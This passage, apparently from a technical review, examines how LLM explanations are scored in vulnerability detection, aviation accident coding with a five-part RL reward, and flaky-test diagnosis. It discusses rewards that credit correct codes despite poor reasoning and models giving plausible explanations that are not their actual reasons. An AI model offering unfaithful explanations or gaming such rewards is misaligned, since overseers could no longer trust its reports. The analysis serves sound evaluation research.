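DAGVUL nearly eliminated false alarms, but it found and correctly explained 11 fewer flaws than the untrained model. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed flaw does compared with a wasted investigation, which F1 doesn't take into account. The test set is also small enough that a few answers could change the ranking.

The numbered steps are useful for post-hoc verification because a reader who doubts an inference can look in the code for the facts it cites. Like any other explanation, though, the steps don't show what the model's verdict depended on.

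In *VULREAD*, which also uses the fixed list, Mukhtar, Yao and colleagues (2026) had a larger model write two explanations for each function in a training set, one consistent with the correct label and one deliberately flawed. They trained smaller models to prefer the first. A knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, connected the CWE types to 13 broader classes and to the kinds of code in which they occur.

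They tested the effect of the graph on a dataset with 267 types of weakness. The main measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for all the types, which gives rare types as much weight as common ones. The graph helped the model find the right type, raising macro-F1 from 0.05 to 0.30, though that is still low.

The study presents these scores as a measure of reasoning, but the researchers calculated them by comparing the CWE number in each explanation with the recorded one. An explanation that names the right type gets full credit even if it identifies the wrong line as the cause or contains nothing else. Mukhtar and colleagues also report that when the graph suggests several types, the model may list them and conclude that the function could have any of them. Such an answer uses terms from the taxonomy without identifying a specific cause.

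### Rewarding several causes at once

Aviation accidents often have several causes, so investigators need a taxonomy that allows more than one. Many use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which has codes for errors such as poor judgement and for the conditions behind them, such as inadequate training. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2025), in *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to read accident reports and choose from ten of these codes. The model wrote its reasoning first and then listed the codes. Its reward had five parts:

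| What the reward is for | Amount |
|---|---|
| Exactly the right set of codes | 2 |
| Some of the right codes | 0.1 + 0.9 × the share of right codes found |
| The required format | 0.25 |
| Each code that doesn't exist | −0.25 |
| Reasoning, as graded by GPT-5 nano | 0, 0.25 or 0.5 |

On 100 test reports, training raised the share for which the model listed exactly the right codes from 4% to 18%, and the share for which it listed at least one right code from 74% to 88%. The at-least-one measure is too easy, because a model that listed all ten codes every time would score 100%. The exact-match measure is very strict, since a single extra code makes an answer wrong.

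Counting individual codes shows the effect of training more clearly. The share of chosen codes that were right rose from 34% to 52%, and the share of right codes that the model chose rose from 56% to 69%. Almost half the codes it chose after training were still wrong.

The penalty for invented codes is worth copying. Early in training, the model often listed codes that don't exist, but it did so much less after about 400 of the 1,000 training steps. A fixed list makes this error easy to detect automatically, whereas in free text, a cause that looks invented might be an accurate description in unfamiliar words.

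The reward does much less to improve the explanations. An answer with exactly the right codes and bad reasoning scores at least 2.25 points, while one with good reasoning and completely wrong codes scores at most 0.75. The reasoning score is also weak evidence of correctness, because GPT-5 nano judged whether the reasoning was coherent and relevant to the accident report, which is closer to measuring plausibility. Ahmadi and colleagues report better codes after training, but they didn't have anyone check the explanations from before and after training against the investigators' findings.

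### A correct category with a poor explanation

Suppose that three models choose "randomness" for issue #5217. The category is correct, but the explanations, all invented, differ:

| Explanation | Assessment |
|---|---|
| "The outcome of this test is random." | Superficial, because it only restates the category |
| "The simulator adds random noise to each measurement." | A mismatch, because the noise isn't what made this test fail |
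| "Neither call to `random_circuit` sets a seed." | Correct and specific, but possibly not the model's reason |

Scoring by category gives all three explanations full marks. To catch the second one, the evaluator has to compare its stated cause with the fix.

A swap test can catch the first, but only if the comparison cases come from the same category. Even "a seed is missing" might then be too general, since developers fixed 12 of the 14 randomness cases in the quantum collection by setting a seed. The explanation would have to specify which call lacks a seed and what that call produces.

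The third explanation might be unfaithful even though everything it states is true. *NeuroFlake* (2026) points out that language models that classify flaky tests can memorize surface cues, such as a variable called `sleep`, without understanding the fault. Timing problems are common in code that sleeps, so the cue often leads to the right category. For #5217, a model could rely on the word "random" in `random_circuit` in the same way.

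A counterfactual test that adds the missing seeds can show whether the model relied on that word, but only if the list includes "unknown" or "not flaky". If the model has to choose one of nine causes of flakiness, it may repeat "randomness" because nothing else fits better, and the evaluator won't learn why it chose that cause the first time.
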